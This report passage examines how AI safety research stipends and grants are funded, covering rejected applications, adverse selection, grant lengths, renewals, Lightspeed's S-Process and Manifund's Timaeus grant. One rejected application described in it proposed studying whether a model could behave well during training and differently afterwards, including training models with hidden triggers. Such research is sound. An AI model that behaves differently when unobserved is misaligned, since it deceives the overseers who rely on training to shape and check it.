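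The fund also turned down a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies, who asked for $50,000 for six months. He planned to take technical courses, run interpretability experiments on a game-playing system and prepare for interviews at AI safety organisations. He had changed career successfully before, and this was his first request. The grant would have covered half his previous salary, which implies that he had been earning about $200,000 a year. Under the fund's rule of thumb, he could have asked for 70 per cent. But he had no alignment research to show, and someone with his experience could perhaps have found a job without the grant.

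The most expensive of these requests was for $130,000 for a year of independent research. The applicant wanted to use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models with many redundant parameters learn, to understand what kinds of solution training favours. Several well-received posts supported the application. But the plan also covered collective identity, the theory of value, interpretability and corrigibility (whether an AI system will accept correction), which is a lot for one year. The request came to about $10,800 a month, compared with a median of roughly $6,200 for the real stipends of 2023–24, although it included computing and the cost of living in an expensive area. The fund rejected this request too, without saying whether its cost or breadth had counted against it.

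The fifth application, from the November 2024 set, was for $60,000 over six months to study whether language models can tell past from future events, and whether a model could use that knowledge to behave well during training and differently afterwards. The researcher had published in major machine-learning venues and planned specific experiments, including training models with hidden triggers and testing ways to remove the bad behaviour. However, none of the listed publications was about deception, and the monthly rate was $10,000. The fund hasn't published the decision, as the set mixes narrow approvals with narrow rejections and doesn't label them. One reader complained that the verdicts were what they most wanted to know.

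### What moved an application above or below the bar

Readers of the November 2023 examples asked to see grants just above the bar, and the fund answered that they looked much like the rejected ones. Some of this similarity is inevitable, because an applicant with excellent references ends up near the bar only if another part of the application is weak. The near misses will therefore include many applicants with good references. Among all applications, references probably mattered a good deal more than these examples suggest.

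The results of a previous grant seem to have been especially important. Zhang thought mediocre results might be the most common reason for refusal among the cases in a separate post that August. In the November examples, the fund also declined to pay $25,000 for further work on a language model that plays chess, after an earlier grant had produced a training dataset and some initial analysis. This makes a newcomer's first grant partly a test, which is rather harsh if the grant was meant for learning.

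In the question session hosted by Zhang, one manager explained that sometimes nobody at the fund believed a project could make a large difference, but the applicant had done useful work before or had endorsements from people who had. Managers differed in how much weight they gave to such past work and endorsements. A mentor's enthusiasm evidently couldn't make up for a proposal the managers found weak. They saw access to good mentors as a reason to prefer a research group to a lone applicant, though Zhang guessed that the fund leaned slightly towards individuals in practice.

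Asking for little money wasn't enough to secure a grant either. A master's graduate in mathematical physics with high grades and a strong reference asked for $5,000 to spend three months researching how AI systems might learn human values. The managers narrowly rejected the application, partly because they doubted the problem was tractable. In the August scheme, a $2,000 trip for a PhD student to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference appeared only at the $10 million level, because the managers didn't think the research would have much impact.

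The managers could disagree about requests for large amounts, even when the application was better than average. Some looked only at whether the expected benefit justified the cost, while others cared about fairness between grantees or normal pay in the applicant's field. The fund fairly regularly offered people less than they had asked for. A 20 per cent cut gives a funder 25 per cent more value per dollar if the applicant still does the same work, but many applicants had other options that made the lower offer unattractive.

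One manager said that two or three people usually rated an application, and that more did when the decision was close or the stakes were high.

### When other funders have already said no

Linchuan Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), warned in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that one of these rejected projects might be a case of adverse selection, even if it looks good to a new donor. In adverse selection, the opportunities still open to a newcomer are worse than average because better-informed people have passed them over.

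Suppose 100 proposals look equally good to outsiders, but 20 have a serious hidden flaw. A well-informed fund spots all 20 and pays for 60 of the 80 sound ones. Half of the 40 remaining proposals are flawed, up from a fifth of the original 100. If the fund can afford only 20 of the sound proposals, 80 remain and a quarter of them are flawed. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of a serious flaw when the funder is short of money, as the Long-Term Future Fund was in 2023.

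The post's cases, which Zhang anonymised and sometimes merged, vary in how private the problem was. In some, a specialist outside the fund said that a supposedly new line of research was common in the field, or that the applicant's published work lacked rigour. In others, an earlier grant had produced nothing and the grantee had not explained why. A few involved credible evidence of plagiarism, invented data or harm to colleagues. Some donors had backed projects that the fund had already rejected, because they were confident it would fund them too, only more slowly. Zhang picked the cases partly because they showed possible harms, and wrote that most rejections happened simply because the expected results didn't justify the cost.

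Other funders have also said that applications can fail for reasons other than quality. The blog Astral Codex Ten's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organiser told the other applicants that many of their ideas were great, and that some had missed out because of conflicts of interest, lack of money or the difficulty of evaluating them in enough depth. In the 2023 question session, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker cautioned against reading much into that funder's failure to support a project, because its staff were so short of time.

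Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, questioned whether new funders should put much effort into avoiding projects that other funders had rejected. Chen favoured hits-based giving, modelled on early investment in start-ups. If one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, funding them all yields +600. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad grant can also do harm. Chen accepted that whether funding everything does more good than harm depends on the numbers. If two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding everything yields −1,000.

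Chen's first set of numbers seems more accurate for a typical research stipend. If six months of interpretability research turns out poorly, the main loss is the grant money. Careful private checks are easier to justify for outreach, work with dangerous information, or projects that put someone in charge of others.

### Whether private references favour insiders

Checking applicants through private conversations gives an advantage to people the grantmakers' friends already know. Of roughly 200 leading applications that one manager looked at in 2023, 50 to 60 per cent came from people who had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, including its events, local groups and personal connections. For many of these applicants, managers could probably find someone who knew them. When an academic from a field with few links to AI safety applied, Linch had to look for an acquaintance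 in the same general area, and the person he found didn't know the applicant's specialism. The fund rejected the application after hearing that the published work fell short of the wider field's standards. The rejection may well have been right, but an applicant known to the managers' friends would probably have had a better-informed referee.

Other funders have relied on networks more openly. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, that programme chose its evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, says on its *Grantmaking* page that limited capacity restricts it to researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Such rules save time and screen out some bad applicants, but they exclude good researchers whom no expert has met. The Long-Term Future Fund let anyone apply,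 and the theorist's case suggests that a respected expert's backing didn't guarantee a grant. The fund never published approval rates for applicants with and without personal connections, so nobody can say how much connections helped.

Private information can also be wrong. Zhang once began investigating minor concerns about an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already paid for the project. As far as Zhang could tell, the concerns later proved unfounded. If every funder had shared the concerns and deferred to them, a sound project might have gone without money. The fund seldom gave rejected applicants detailed reasons, so an applicant rejected over such concerns would have had little chance to correct the mistake.

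One commenter objected that if an allegation is too sensitive or too uncertain to publish, it is also risky to share privately. They thought funders should report proven fraud openly and judge the quality of research for themselves. Zhang partly agreed, and would not have told other funders that a proposal had missed the bar or that a grantee's public work was poor, since they could assess both themselves. But Zhang wanted to pass on findings about character, and specialists' opinions that another funder might not think to seek. Sharing findings of misconduct is sensible, because the next funder could otherwise repeat an avoidable mistake. The case for sharing specialists' opinions is weaker, because several funders may then rely on the same one.

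Two platforms that opened in 2026 handle the problem differently. On Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators share applications and can read one another's assessments, but nobody can veto another funder's grant. Evaluators can restrict who sees sensitive material, and applicants can't see the assessments at all. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that applications, reviews and decisions should be public, because experienced grantmakers' real opinions otherwise stay in private conversations that new donors never hear. When a reader asked about the risks, a team member replied that they hadn't yet decided how to handle negative comments and might show them only to verified funders.

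## One-off grants, renewals and multi-year fellowships

Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's alignment stipends in 2023–24 lasted six months or less, so researchers who wanted to continue soon had to find more money or a job. Other funders either made a single grant for a career change, expecting the person to need no more, or committed enough money to cover a whole PhD.

### Open Philanthropy's transition funding

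In 2020, Open Philanthropy launched a programme for people early in their careers, mainly to pay for graduate study. It later renamed the programme "career development and transition funding" and opened it to people at any stage. It also clarified that it would fund unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and online courses, as it had already been doing. It still expected a large fraction of the grants to be for graduate study.

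The announcement describes ten suitable applicants, six of whom want support for a stated period. Two want three months, one wants four, two want six months, and a professor wants a year's sabbatical.

Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists the programme's spending as $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, although Good Ventures last updated the figure in June 2025. Two months earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Support for Career Development and Transitions* listed $6,725,013 for 2022 to 2024, or about $2.2 million a year. The money supported careers that might reduce any global catastrophic risk, including pandemics. Neither funder gives the number of recipients or the share that went to alignment, so outsiders can't calculate an average grant.

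Open Philanthropy also lists two awards for early-career individuals, of about $1.77 million and about $4.88 million, each covering two years. If none of these entries overlap, the total is about $14.1 million, equal to 40 per cent of the Long-Term Future Fund's total lifetime spending.

In mid-2026 Coefficient Giving was still accepting applications and aimed to answer them within six weeks. That May it began evaluating them jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. It said this would last several weeks and that it would still make the final decisions. The application allows half as many words for the proposal and personal statement as Open Philanthropy's did.

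Coefficient Giving wants to pay only where its money makes a difference, and may turn down promising people who have equivalent support from elsewhere. Grantees must report any other income they receive during the grant, and the funder may then change the amount or the period. This makes sense for a transition grant, but a grantee who finds paid work in the third month can't count on receiving the full award.

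### Is a year long enough?

Mathieu Putz, who worked on the programme at Open Philanthropy, told Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund in an online discussion that its grants were one-off by default. Putz thought most grantees understood this, since this was clear from the programme's name and most of them didn't reapply. When the programme funded independent research, staff sometimes told the grantee explicitly that a renewal was unlikely. Most grants lasted less than a year, though grants for PhDs were the main exception. Putz guessed that most recipients found paid positions within a year.

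Habryka had warned readers not to leave a job on the promise of one year's funding. He wrote that career changes usually take longer, and that a second year's funding might depend on whether the work suited Open Philanthropy's politics and reputation. He advised applicants to negotiate for two or three years, or to find another funder for the later years. After Putz's explanation, Habryka agreed that shorter grants were reasonable for much of this funding. But he still thought it was risky to rely on finding a job within a year, because few organisations at the time could afford to pay for good work.

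Neither Putz nor Habryka gave any outcome data. Putz worked for the funder and was better placed to know what became of its grantees, but he offered only a guess and didn't say whether the paid positions were in AI safety. Habryka had a grievance because he ran Lightcone Infrastructure, which he said could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. He also acknowledged that well-informed people disputed parts of his wider criticism of the funder.

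The right grant length depends partly on what the applicant gives up. A software engineer who can return to industry loses little if a six-month grant leads to nothing further, but an academic who resigns a permanent post could lose their career. Habryka's advice is sound for the academic, even if Putz was right about the typical grantee.

The four success stories that Coefficient Giving publishes fit both accounts. Bryce Cai found work during his grant and estimates that he would have moved into AI safety several months later without it. Alexandra Souly took well over a year to reach the British government's AI Security Institute, after a summer of study, a master's degree and an internship. Cecil Abungu received one grant in early 2020 and another in late 2021 for a PhD at Cambridge, so the funder does make exceptions to its one-off rule.

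Grantees now have to report new income, so Coefficient Giving could answer part of the question itself by counting how many find a job before their money runs out.

### Five years for a PhD student

The Open Phil AI Fellowship made a much longer commitment to PhD students in AI who wanted to make the technology's long-term effects a focus of their research. It offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal after that (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Each year included a $40,000 stipend plus tuition and fees.

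The 2022 class of eleven students received about $1.84 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Each student's share was about $167,000, or $33,500 a year. Earlier classes cost more per student.

| Class | Total | Students | Per student | Per student per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,325,000 | 8 | $290,600 | $58,100 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 | 10 | $230,000 | $46,000 |
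| 2021 | $1,000,000 | 4 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 | 11 | $167,300 | $33,500 |

The 2022 figure is misleadingly low. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid half the cost for five of the students. If each of those five counts as half a student, the yearly cost per student rises to about $43,300. The class also included Adam Gleave, the Long-Term Future Fund manager, who was already in the fifth year of his PhD and so probably needed much less than five years of support.

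Across the four classes, the average was about $226,000 per student over five years. At the Long-Term Future Fund's median rate of $6,200 a month, a funder could have used the same money to try out about six people for six months each. A year of PhD support costs less, about $45,000 compared with $79,000 for a year of the fund's stipends in 2023–24, and a PhD student normally has a supervisor. But the funder has to choose the student before seeing much research, and has less chance to change its mind.

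The fellowship may also have made less difference to its recipients than one would expect for the price. Open Philanthropy invited applications from students who already had funding, if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them, whereas its transition programme may refuse such people. Many of the 2022 fellows had places at leading universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and Cambridge, and would probably have done a PhD anyway. The benefit to them was more freedom to choose their research, and a community of students and professors interested in the same risks.

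Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page lists a class for every year from 2018 to 2022 and none since. The funder does not appear to have published a reason for stopping or an assessment of what the fellows achieved. It is too early to judge the 2022 class in full, since its five years run until 2027, but the first class began in 2018, long enough ago to assess.

The Future of Life Institute ran a similar fellowship. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* notice describes five years of funding with a possible extension, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research costs. But the institute will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, according to its *Fellowships* page, which gives no date for reopening. The page describes the fellows' impact as "deep and lasting" but gives no figures. New PhD students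 can still apply to Coefficient Giving's transition programme.

### Renewals at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's approach fell between a one-off payment and a five-year commitment. In its December 2020 question session, the fund said it would happily renew a grant if the person was making strong progress and working independently was still their best option. It renewed its support for Robert Miles and Joe Collman in its last round of 2020, having first funded Miles in April 2019 and Collman that November.

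Gleave said the bar tended to be higher for renewals, since even a hits-based funder has no reason to pay again for something that clearly isn't working.

This "higher bar" could arise even if the fund required the same expected value for renewals as for first grants. Suppose it supports ten newcomers, each with a one in five chance of becoming an excellent researcher, because two excellent researchers would justify the cost of all ten. Six months later, it has some idea which two they are. The other eight now have a much lower expected value, so most of them fail the same test they passed before.

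The reasoning is sound if six months is enough to tell the two groups apart. Logan Smith's case suggests that six months isn't always enough, since his work on sparse autoencoders came only after at least two stipends for other subjects. Nobody has published how the managers rated those earlier projects, but a fund that renewed only obvious successes might have stopped supporting him too soon.

The participant who asked about renewals in 2020 worried that people would take a grant, run out of money and go back to safer work in universities or established organisations. Habryka shared the concern and said the fund hadn't found a great solution. The managers sometimes passed applications to other funders with the applicant's permission, but had no organised way to find grantees further funding. Gleave considered copying the "demo days" at which start-ups pitch to investors, but doubted there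 were enough potential funders to make them worthwhile.

Habryka wanted the fund to specialise in early support, much as a venture capital firm does, and leave established projects to other funders. He was trying to predict better which projects would attract long-term money. This division of labour is sensible for organisations, whose funding Open Philanthropy might take over. It offered less to independent researchers, because few other funders made small grants to individuals.

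EA Funds told applicants that it typically made one-off decisions and had some turnover among its managers, but would consider supporting people for longer. It was also willing to estimate for grantees how hard future funding would be to get. Such an estimate takes a funder almost no effort, and it would help a grantee decide when to start looking for a job.

For a short time in early 2025, the fund couldn't support an ordinary six-month project. Its application form required grants to end by 31 August, and Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024), in *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, had expected to pay most successful applicants by the end of April, which would have left four months. In February, a few days before applications closed, Caleb Parikh announced that the fund had lifted the restriction. One reader asked what had caused the restriction, but nobody answered in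 the comments.

### What reapplying costs a researcher

If a researcher on a six-month stipend starts a renewal application at the beginning of month four, the fund will judge three months of research. A newcomer may have spent that time on little more than learning the methods and getting the first experiments to run.

While they wait for an answer, sensible grantees also look for jobs and other funders. The table shows the time lost if this search takes one day a week or half the week. Both totals include the week spent on the application.

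| Wait for an answer | Answer arrives | Lost at one day a week | Lost at half the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | end of week 17 | 1.6 weeks (6%) | 2.5 weeks (10%) |
| 6 weeks | end of week 20 | 2.2 weeks (8%) | 4 weeks (15%) |
| 12 weeks | end of week 26 | 3.4 weeks (13%) | 7 weeks (27%) |

The two shorter waits are the fund's own targets from 2021, when it aimed to decide most applications within 21 days and all within 42 (Jonas_, 2021, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)*). Many applicants in later years waited longer. Payment could add to the delay because the fund usually sent money only once a month, according to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*.

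The 12-week wait is close to what some applicants faced when the fund returned to fixed rounds in 2025. A researcher whose stipend ran from October to March and who applied a week into January would have entered the round that closed on 15 February. Linch and colleagues promised a decision by 31 March, the day the stipend ended, and most of the money by 30 April, so even a successful applicant could have gone a month without pay. The fund kept a faster route for urgent cases but warned that those applications would be less likely to succeed.

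At $6,200 a month, the losses in the table are worth about $2,300 to $10,000. The hours are guesses, and some of the time isn't wasted, because writing up three months of work can help a researcher see what to do next. A grantee who is happy to leave for a job also loses less by looking for one.

### Would three-month grants save money?

In 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, a prospective donor suggested paying grants in instalments. The fund could give applicants half of what they had asked for and hold another round three months later, when larger donors might have come forward. Parikh had suggested that a dollar was worth considerably more to the fund during the shortage than it would be afterwards. The donor estimated the possible gain at 40 per cent, and preferred supporting 14 researchers this way to giving ten of similar quality all the money upfront.

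One of the fund's managers replied that even a 12-month grant was already hard on an independent researcher. If only three months were guaranteed, the manager expected some people to leave for universities and companies, and many of the others to spend much of their time looking for jobs. A project leader would struggle to hire anyone on such terms, and the fund might not be able to support a graduate student for part of a semester.

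The donor accepted that all this made instalments worse for researchers, but still thought 40 per cent was a lot to give up. On the donor's figures, that seems right. Fourteen researchers would get as much done as ten even if each lost 29 per cent of their time, or about seven and a half weeks in six months, which is slightly more than the worst case in the table. However, the calculation leaves out people who quit, and with a week for writing and a six-week wait, researchers would have to start the second application after only six weeks of research.

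The manager's better objection was that the later money might never arrive. The fund was comparing $100,000 it already had with $140,000 that a donor might be privately considering giving. The manager asked any such donor to make an explicit commitment so the fund could plan around it. The donor found this reasonable but pointed out that it addressed a different question. The exchange ended without settling whether instalments would work if the second payment were certain.

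### The case for longer grants

In *ryancarey's shortform*, ryancarey proposed grants of two to five years. He wrote that about 12 months seemed to be the norm even for highly capable people, and that longer grants would save applicants and evaluators time. He thought the main benefit would be job security, which matters more as people get older or have children. He suggested that grantmakers might overlook this because they usually have permanent jobs.

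He also thought a stable income could cost a funder less than higher pay or a better office. Some people had applied every year without being refused and would probably return money they didn't need, so a longer commitment to them would waste very little.

The figures for the six-month stipend give a rough idea of who those people are. Promising a second six months upfront costs about $37,200, which is wasted if the funder would otherwise have refused the renewal. With a six-week wait, making everyone reapply wastes 8 to 15 per cent of the first stipend. The upfront promise is cheaper only if the chance of renewal is above about 85 to 92 per cent. For a newcomer with an even chance of renewal, the promise would waste $18,600 on average, several times the cost of reapplying. These estimates leave out the evaluators' time and the value of security to the researcher, both of which strengthen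 the case for longer grants.

People with settled careers may not apply at all without longer grants. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career*, written by someone in mid-career, asked which funders could make a long-term commitment and whether everyone else was using grants as a step towards a job. If so, the writer reasoned, people who value stability should apply for jobs, although they would then have less freedom to set their own research agenda. Putz essentially confirmed that grants from Open Philanthropy's transition programme were a step towards a job.

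A funder can also promise more money while keeping the right to stop. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. BlueDot agrees on the length of the grant with each grantee. Grantees must work on the transition full-time and send a short progress report every week, and BlueDot talks with them regularly to decide whether the plan should continue, change or narrow. Those who find a full-time job return the unspent money.

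With this arrangement, a researcher doesn't have to write a new application halfway through, and the funder learns about a failing project within weeks. The grantee's position still isn't fully secure, since a bad conversation could end the plan early. The arrangement also takes much more staff time than the Long-Term Future Fund ever had. If 84 grantees were active at once and each weekly report took 15 minutes to read and answer, the reports alone would take 21 hours a week.

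## Fast rounds and delegated budgets: Lightspeed Grants and Manifund

Oliver Habryka had worked on grants for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and thought both applicants and donors deserved a better process. Applicants could wait months for an answer, and donors often held back to see whether someone else would pay first, which he called "donor chicken". In June 2023 his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, opened Lightspeed Grants to speed up the process. Manifund gave its first regrantors their budgets that summer.

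### How Lightspeed divided its money

Lightcone Infrastructure designed an application form that took an hour or two to complete and invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million. About five evaluators then estimated how much good each project would do at different levels of funding. An evaluator might value the first $30,000 for a project highly and the next $30,000 much less. Each funder decided how much money to entrust to each evaluator, and software calculated the grants. This method is called the S-Process, short for "simulation process", because funders and evaluators can try out many ways of dividing the money before settling on one.

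Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each and both want to give $60,000 to project X. The first would spend her other $40,000 on project Y, and the second would spend his on project Z. The software splits the cost of X between them and refunds $30,000 to each, so X gets $60,000 instead of $120,000. They spend the refunds on the next projects on their own lists, and the software repeats these steps until almost nothing is left to refund. If four evaluators had agreed on X, each would have paid $15,000.

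Project Y is funded even though only one evaluator wanted to fund it. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's averaging, a low score from the other evaluator could have prevented this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says the S-Process generally favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone likes.

The refunds reduce donor chicken but don't remove it. If the first evaluator left X off her list, the second would pay the whole $60,000, and she would have $100,000 for her other choices instead of $70,000. The process therefore still relies on evaluators to rank projects honestly.

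Applicants who couldn't wait up to 60 days could ask for a venture grant. Each member of an existing Survival and Flourishing Fund scheme had a budget and could approve an application alone, with an answer due within 14 days. The main evaluators later reviewed these grants and raised or cut the budget of the person who had made them. That gave each grantor a track record, but after a few weeks there was little research to judge, so the review probably measured the grantor's agreement with the evaluators more than the grants' results.

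Habryka later said Lightspeed told applicants within two weeks whether they would get a fast grant. It announced the main decisions at the deadline or a week or two afterwards.

### More good applications than money

Lightspeed received about 600 requests, totaling around $150 million at the applicants' default amounts (an average of $250,000 each) and $350 million at their maximums. Habryka identified $15 million to $20 million in grants he would have made at his usual bar, and guessed that with more time he could have found another $5 million to $10 million. He expected Lightspeed to pay out $5 million to $10 million.

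The final recommendations totalled $9.62 million, nearly twice the $5 million budget announced at launch, but about half to two-thirds of the amount Habryka had identified and 6 per cent of what applicants had requested. His estimate was one evaluator's opinion, and his colleagues had different lists. But it suggests that a faster process did little to relieve the shortage of money, which was also forcing the Long-Term Future Fund to turn people away that summer.

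### The researchers Lightspeed funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of 2023 lists Lightspeed's grants, but most entries for individuals give only a surname and a few words about the project. According to the table, a Lightspeed announcement would provide further details. Habryka said a retrospective might come out soon, but Lightcone doesn't appear to have published one.

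At least 21 entries look like grants to individuals for technical alignment research or training. The count includes titles with a surname and a recognisable alignment topic, plus two people who also appear in the Long-Term Future Fund's records. This table lists twelve of them.

| Listed as | Total | First instalment |
|---|---|---|
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 |
| Wang AI Safety Research | $244,500 | $233,500 |
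| Carey AI Safety Research | $191,000 | $0 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 | $69,900 |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $88,000 | $71,000 |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 | $57,500 |
| Monson Energy Surface Extraction | $62,800 | $40,800 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $52,000 | $0 |
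| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | $31,900 |
| Hu Alignment Upskilling | $10,600 | $9,600 |

The other nine surnames are Bhatt, Hiremath, Howe, Jose, Khan, Krachun, Levoso, Pope and Raffel. Monson is presumably Nathaniel Monson, and Bloom is probably Joseph Bloom, both of whom received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The 21 grants total about $1.63 million, a sixth of the round. Their median is $60,000, compared with $32,300 for the Long-Term Future Fund's alignment stipends in 2023–24. Lightspeed didn't publish the length of its grants, so the higher median may reflect higher pay or longer grants. Some of the grants listed under a surname may also have funded small teams.

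Six of the 21, including Bloom and Carey, received nothing in the first instalment and a total of $461,000 in the second. Habryka said extra money had allowed Lightspeed to reverse some rejections, and theirs were probably among them. If so, they became grantees because the budget grew, with no change in their applications.

### Why there was no second round

The main obstacle to repeating Lightspeed was paying for the work of choosing grants. Lightspeed had paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and Habryka estimated that the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time. He thought Lightcone would need around $500,000 a year to run it again, about 5 per cent of the money Lightspeed had awarded.

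Habryka said Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* largely supports this account. It lists $2,590,000 for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which Habryka said didn't combine well with distributing millions of dollars.

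Lightspeed's successor, Lightcone Commons, instead charges funders a fee of 5 per cent on top of each grant, with 2 per cent going to the evaluators and 3 per cent to the platform. Habryka expected about $20 million for the first round, including $10 million that Jaan Tallinn had offered on condition that others matched it.

The new platform also reimburses people who make fast grants if the next round funds the same project. If someone gives a project $10,000 straight away and the round later awards it money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back to the grantor's budget, so a small funder can fund a project early and recover the money. Lightcone was due to announce the first recommendations by 23 October 2026, which is too recent for any research results.

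### The Future Fund's experiment with regranting

The FTX Future Fund tried regranting on a far larger scale than Manifund. It launched in February 2022 and gave more than 100 regrantors budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million by mid-June. Most of these grants were small, with 110 of them under $50,000 and totaling about $2 million. Most of the money went to the 11 grants of at least $500,000, which totaled $23 million.

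More than 30 regrants of $1,450 to $175,000 funded career changes and talent development. Thomas Kwa, who later appeared on the Long-Term Future Fund's list, received $37,500 for AI safety research. More than 20 regrants of $3,000 to $20,000 paid for university students to study or do research over the summer, mainly in AI safety.

The fund's staff usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications and funded 69. That comparison leaves out the regrantors' own time. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their full budgets and received larger ones.

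Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't have known about most of the projects without the regrantors, but that they would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. The regrantors were therefore more useful for finding projects than for backing ideas that the staff would have rejected. Part of regranting's appeal under hits-based giving is that it can fund unpopular ideas, and these results support that use less strongly.

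The fund gave some participants their own budgets and let others only recommend grants, and it assigned people to these programmes partly at random. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether controlling a budget made people more active or changed what they chose. In June, the fund's verdict on the new people and projects was "promising signs, but too early to tell". The staff planned a systematic review for October, but the fund shut down in November when FTX collapsed, as EA Forum's *Future Fund* page records. No comparison of the two groups appears to have been published.

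### Manifund and Timaeus

Manifund began its own programme in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor, plus smaller grants. By 2025 it was giving regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. They could fund individuals without charitable status, and Manifund handled the legal agreement and payment.

*What makes a good "regrant"?* (April 2025) assessed three of Manifund's favourite AI safety regrants and three that had fitted the programme less well. Jesse Richardson wrote it soon after joining Manifund, which was seeking donors for the 2025 programme, and described the judgements as "low-confidence, hot takes".

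The review's main success was a $143,200 grant to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues in August 2023. It funded a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The researchers suspected that much of this structure forms in abrupt phase transitions, which they hoped to detect using singular learning theory. They planned to look for these transitions in models whose internal structure was already familiar, and then decide whether the approach was worth pursuing. One of the four, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had held a Long-Term Future Fund stipend in 2019.

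The largest contribution came from Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson considered this an ideal case for regranting, because a donor might know that Hubinger was an expert without knowing which former trainees he thought most promising. Hubinger could judge Hoogland from months of contact instead of a proposal and a few references.

Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd also contributed. Richardson regards support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good, but these four did not decide independently. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* reports that Weinberg had offered to add 10 per cent to other regrantors' contributions and that Hubinger accepted. According to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, Weinberg and Kidd gave because Hubinger had funded and endorsed the project. The case is therefore mainly evidence for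 the judgement of one well-informed person, Hubinger.

### What the Timaeus grant changed

The team launched a research organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023. Hoogland said Manifund's money was the first they had received for research and let them start months earlier. This is believable, because their next large grant didn't arrive until later that autumn. Richardson puts that grant at $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the fund's table shows $426,000 from its main round and $29,400 from Lightspeed, or about $455,000 in total.

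It is harder to tell whether Manifund's grant led to the later one. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that it played a significant role, because other funders could see who was backing the team and why. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the money anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table doesn't include reasons, so outsiders can't check. If the fund would have paid regardless, Manifund's grant let the team do research a few months earlier and gave it some security. If Hubinger's public endorsement swayed the decision, Manifund may have made the organisation possible. The earlier research and added security are well supported, but the larger effect rests mostly on Hoogland's impression.

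Richardson was satisfied with the results, citing many papers, a conference in November 2023 and talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Richardson also concluded that developmental interpretability had proved worth pursuing, but admitted being poorly placed to judge how likely it was to succeed.

Timaeus was less successful with a later proposal on Manifund. It asked for $670,000 and received $80,680, according to the project's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*. Partly because of the shortfall, the team didn't try to complete all four planned projects. Larger funders and the British government's AI Security Institute covered the rest of its costs.

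### The claim of a 53-fold return

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which had a $160 million grant. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest for AI safety.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses the merger to estimate what the first grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's money, or $32 million, a 53-fold return on the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the original regrants would now be worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's regranting budget of $5.2 million up to that point.

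Small changes to the assumptions remove most of the margin. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the other $108 million reduces the value of the regrants to about $5.2 million, the same as the budget.

The estimate also leaves out dilution, which shrinks early investors' share of a company each time it sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early stake would be worth about $3.9 million, even with the full $160 million.

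Manifund treats all 2023 donations as a single funding round, so its calculation gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's autumn grant the same 53-fold return. The calculation therefore can't support the post's argument that Manifund's money was more valuable because it came a few months earlier. It also measures how much money people later raised, which is a poor proxy for what their research achieved. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, and Manifund estimated that about half the founding team came from the AI Security Institute. If Coefficient Giving was mainly backing Irving, crediting Timaeus with even 20 per cent may be too much.

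### The less suitable grants

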